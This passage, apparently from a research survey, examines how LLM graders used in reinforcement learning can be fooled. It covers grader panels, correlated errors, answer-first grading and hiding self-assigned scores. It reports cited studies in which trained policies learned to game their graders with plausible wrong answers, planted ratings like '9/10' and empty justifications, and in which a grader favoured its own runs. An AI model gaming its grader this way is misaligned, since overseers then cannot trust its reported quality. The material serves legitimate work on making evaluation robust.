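If a developer controls the format, the safest approach is probably to have the model put its confidence in a separate field and hide only that field from the grader. If the user asked for a confidence figure, a program can check that the field contains one, so the answer doesn't lose credit because the grader can't see it. The model may still write ratings outside the field, where the grader will read them, so the developer has to check how often that happens.

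## Several graders, and graders that answer first

Even when a confidence figure is hidden, a grader can still read the praise, test counts and stray ratings in the rest of an answer. A developer can also change the grading, either by using several graders, in the hope that a trick that works on one will fail on another, or by making the grader work out its own answer before it uses the model's.

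### Why a panel should help

Suppose three graders each accept 10% of wrong answers. If they make their mistakes independently, a panel that requires all three to approve will accept only 0.1% of wrong answers, a hundredth of the rate for a single grader.

When several graders score an answer, the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried three rules on panels of reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty that grows with disagreement.

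Whether to use the graders' lowest score or their mean matters when answers contain planted numbers. Say five graders would each give an answer a 6, and a closing "9/10" leads one of them to give it a 7. The lowest score stays at 6, while the mean rises to 6.2. Even with so small a rise, if every other answer in the group scores 6, standard GRPO reinforces the answer with the "9/10" as strongly as if all five graders had added a point. The lowest score is safer, but it also rises if the number sways the strictest grader.

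One biased grader can distort a mean even without any training. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, pools the scores of three graders, two of which are also among the models being tested. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own runs by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models, and that the order at the top of the ranking depended on a single grader.

Coste and colleagues got encouraging results with a panel of five small reward models, using a much larger one as a stand-in for true quality. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules never lowered true quality. Using the mean did lower it when they mislabelled a quarter of the graders' training data to imitate disagreement between human raters. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model to avoid this.

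Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Panels of separately pretrained graders did better than panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both usually beat a single grader. But the researchers also found five habits that every member of a panel rewarded. For example, about half of the chat answers turned into lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the graders' training data. When the graders checked summaries for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary without figures has less to get wrong. This is the opposite of adding numbers to sway a grader.

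### What nine graders are worth

If J graders make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging this many independent graders:

effective number of graders = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.391). All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that LLM graders share pretraining data, model families and later training, so nobody should expect their errors to be independent.

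A developer can't find the part of the error that all the graders share by studying their scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a simple substitution. Suppose a "9/10" in an answer leads every grader to add half a point. The panel would give the same scores to an answer that really was half a point better. Disagreement between the graders reveals only the errors they don't share, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as a known answer, to tell the two cases apart.

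Panels of graders can still help. Afrin and Shihab had graders pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths questions. Compared with single graders, a panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the chosen answer's score by less. Using the panel's lowest score did not clearly beat using its mean. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

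### Wrong answers that convinced three model families

Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests a panel of graders on answers from models that had been trained against a grader. Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each model wrote four answers per training question, graded them without a reference solution, and learned to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the models answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the grader could reward.

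On 1,319 test questions, the rate at which the 4-billion-parameter model accepted its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate stayed roughly level and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the grader's verdicts, not the training method.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it stays small when a policy is good at its task. When the same model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

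Zhou then showed the answers to graders from other model families, which had not been used in the training. The last row of the table is the product of the three individual rates, which is how often all three graders would accept an answer if their errors were independent.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own grader) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
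| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, if independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

The panel did barely better than Llama alone. It also accepted only about 64% of the right answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. This is partly because the graders' errors were correlated. The panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with the roughly 497 expected if errors were independent. But independent graders with the same individual error rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, so the larger problem is that each grader was so easy to convince.

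A panel helped more on programming tasks. Three graders unanimously accepted 16.4% of wrong programs, while the strictest of them alone accepted 25.7%. The panel's rate is still more than twice the rate expected if the graders erred independently, and nobody had trained the policy against a grader.

### One signal behind several verdicts

Zhou's explanation is that graders without a reference solution all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three graders accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each grader then accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their decisions were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. The actual rate in this example is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the rate rises to 0.9³, or 72.9%.

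The general argument assumes that a grader never becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as the answer becomes more plausible, and that the graders' remaining errors are independent once plausibility is fixed. The independence assumption favours the panel, because graders that share further mistakes do even worse. Under these assumptions, Zhou proves that the rate at which all the graders accept a wrong answer is at least the product of their individual acceptance rates. Making wrong answers more plausible also can't lower a panel's acceptance rate if an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer, as in majority and unanimous voting.

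Zhou then trained the policy against the panel, rewarding only answers that all three graders accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The policy had learned to write errors that persuade graders in general, since Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

The results depend somewhat on luck and on the policy. When Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the inflation appeared in three of five runs. All the training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of GRPO.

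### A panel against empty claims

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) come closest to testing a panel of graders against self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The policy was its own grader, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

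Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and write empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one published example, a customer has ordered $15 of food and has to spend $18 to get free delivery, so the right answer is 3. The policy gives the answer 12 at the start, adds the order up to exactly $18, and then calculates 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

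Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four graders: the policy and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms lets one low score pull the result down sharply. If three graders put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the combined probability is 31%, compared with about 75% for an ordinary average. Even this fairly strict way of combining scores did not prevent the collapse, though all four graders were small.

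Telling the grader the correct answers to a few of the training questions did help. With 10% of the answers known, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. The policy couldn't see which questions these were, so claiming that a wrong answer was correct always carried some risk. However, known answers wouldn't do much to discourage the policy from adding "9/10" to the end of a right answer, because the grader would accept that answer anyway.

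The researchers don't report how common the empty claims were or how deleting them affects the reward. The false sums may have mattered more. The result is therefore a warning about panels, but it doesn't measure how well a panel resists self-praise, and it involves no self-assigned scores.

### Answering before grading

In Zhou's tests, requiring a grader to write its own solution first worked much better than only telling it to solve the problem. Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if uncertain. With that answer already in the prompt, the grader accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the grader write "My answer:" and a solution before any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The grader then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could still see the policy's answer throughout.

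That test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But the rate was also 1.2% on the full test set when the grader solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, and the grader accepted 97% of the right answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was the grader and answered first, the false-positive rate was 3.5%.

A simple bound explains why this works:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the grader's own accuracy

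If the policy's answer is wrong and the grader's answer matches it, the grader's answer is wrong too. So on the questions the policy got wrong, the grader can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate was lower because two models that both make a mistake often give different numbers.

The bound holds only if the grader works out its answer independently. Because 71.9% is ten times the bound, Zhou treats it as proof that the policy's answer had leaked into the grader's calculation. But the grader may instead have skipped the calculation and approved whatever looked right. The successful version made the grader answer first and also replaced its judgment with a check for a match, so Zhou's comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

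The method also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for matching the grader's blind solution, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's maths accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader that can't do the task is a poor source of reference answers. In one of Zhou's programming tests, graders chose one of 16 programs as the best, and Zhou measured the gap between how often they approved their choice and how often it passed hidden tests. When graders solved the problem first, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23 percentage points for a grader with 8 billion parameters but widened from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

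*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same weakness in a much stronger grader, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 rounds of eight short programs, with the two best from each round seeding the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests, and Opus 4.8 gave the other half using a grading prompt from a popular software package. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests.

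| Task | Standard grading (two runs) | Grader answers first (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90, 93 | 0, 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37, 41 | 50, 75 |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. Under standard grading, Opus quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. The problem disappeared when Opus wrote its own solution before grading. On the second task, Opus's own solution accepted badly formed durations, and in one run the programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as that solution.

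The success on intervals may have been partly luck. Opus solved that task in only one of three attempts when Gozel tested it, and the method relied on a single attempt per run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times and was hardly fooled even under standard grading. Developers should test a grader on the task itself before relying on its answers. This testing cost Gozel only pennies. The study covered four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect.

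Gozel found 24 relevant grading set-ups in eight popular software packages, and none of them makes the grader answer first. Nine tell the grader to reason step by step with the answer in view, which is close to the version that failed in Zhou's test. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders, but the software is public, so anyone can check these set-ups.

### Would a panel resist a planted number?

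Zhou's policy fooled its graders with tidy wrong answers that contained arithmetic errors, not by adding remarks. These answers became shorter after training. Their plausibility worked on every grader, whereas a "9/10" might raise one grader's score and lower another's. If it did, the shared-signal argument wouldn't apply and a panel of graders could do much better.

Graders disagree about some tricks. Of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues tried, Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only a lone "{". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted the "{" only 13% of the time, but accepted "Thought process:" 37% of the time. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a panel that required both graders to agree, but such a panel couldn't accept any of the patterns more than 13% of the time. For a pattern in 4% of answers, exposure would be at most 1.33, below the level at which any pattern took hold in their main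 runs. In tests of text planted to manipulate a grader, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that panels from mixed model families offered more protection than panels from a single family.

The evidence on numbers is less encouraging. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that an earlier score shifts some graders much more than others, but mostly in the same direction. When the prompt asked for a confidence figure, all 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested preferred a high one, so a panel of those models would share the bias. Even taking the panel's lowest score wouldn't remove it, because if a number raises every grader's score by at least 0.2, the lowest score also rises by at least 0.2.

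No published study seems to have directly measured how much self-assigned scores sway different graders. A developer could test this easily by having each grader score the same answers with and without the "9/10". A grader whose score doesn't change would be useful on a panel that takes the lowest score, as long as it also grades the work well.

### Scoring before reading the self-assessment

For questions with short answers, grading by matching removes the problem. A program that only compares the response's final answer with a reference answer ignores a "9/10", a "95% sure" or a claim about 200 tests. But it also ignores everything else in the response, including the quality of the explanation.

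Open-ended work has no single answer to match. A grader that first wrote its own method for finding a median would probably average the two middle values of an even-length list, and might then notice that the model's answer doesn't. But it would still have to judge how much that omission matters, and a planted number could influence that judgment. Leaving the model's text in view while the grader writes its own answer is also risky. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 copied the policy's answer when it had to write its own first. Zhou suggests having the grader commit to a rubric or runnable tests in advance, but leaves this to future work.

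A closer equivalent for self-assigned scores would be a grader that commits to a score before it reads the answer's remarks about itself. The developer would have to separate those remarks from the rest of the answer, as with score blinding. If the first score is final, the method is the same as score blinding. If the grader then reads the remarks and scores the answer again, the difference between the two scores shows how much the remarks swayed it. A developer could reward the policy using only the first score and log the second to see whether the policy's remarks become more persuasive during training, though nobody appears to have tried this.
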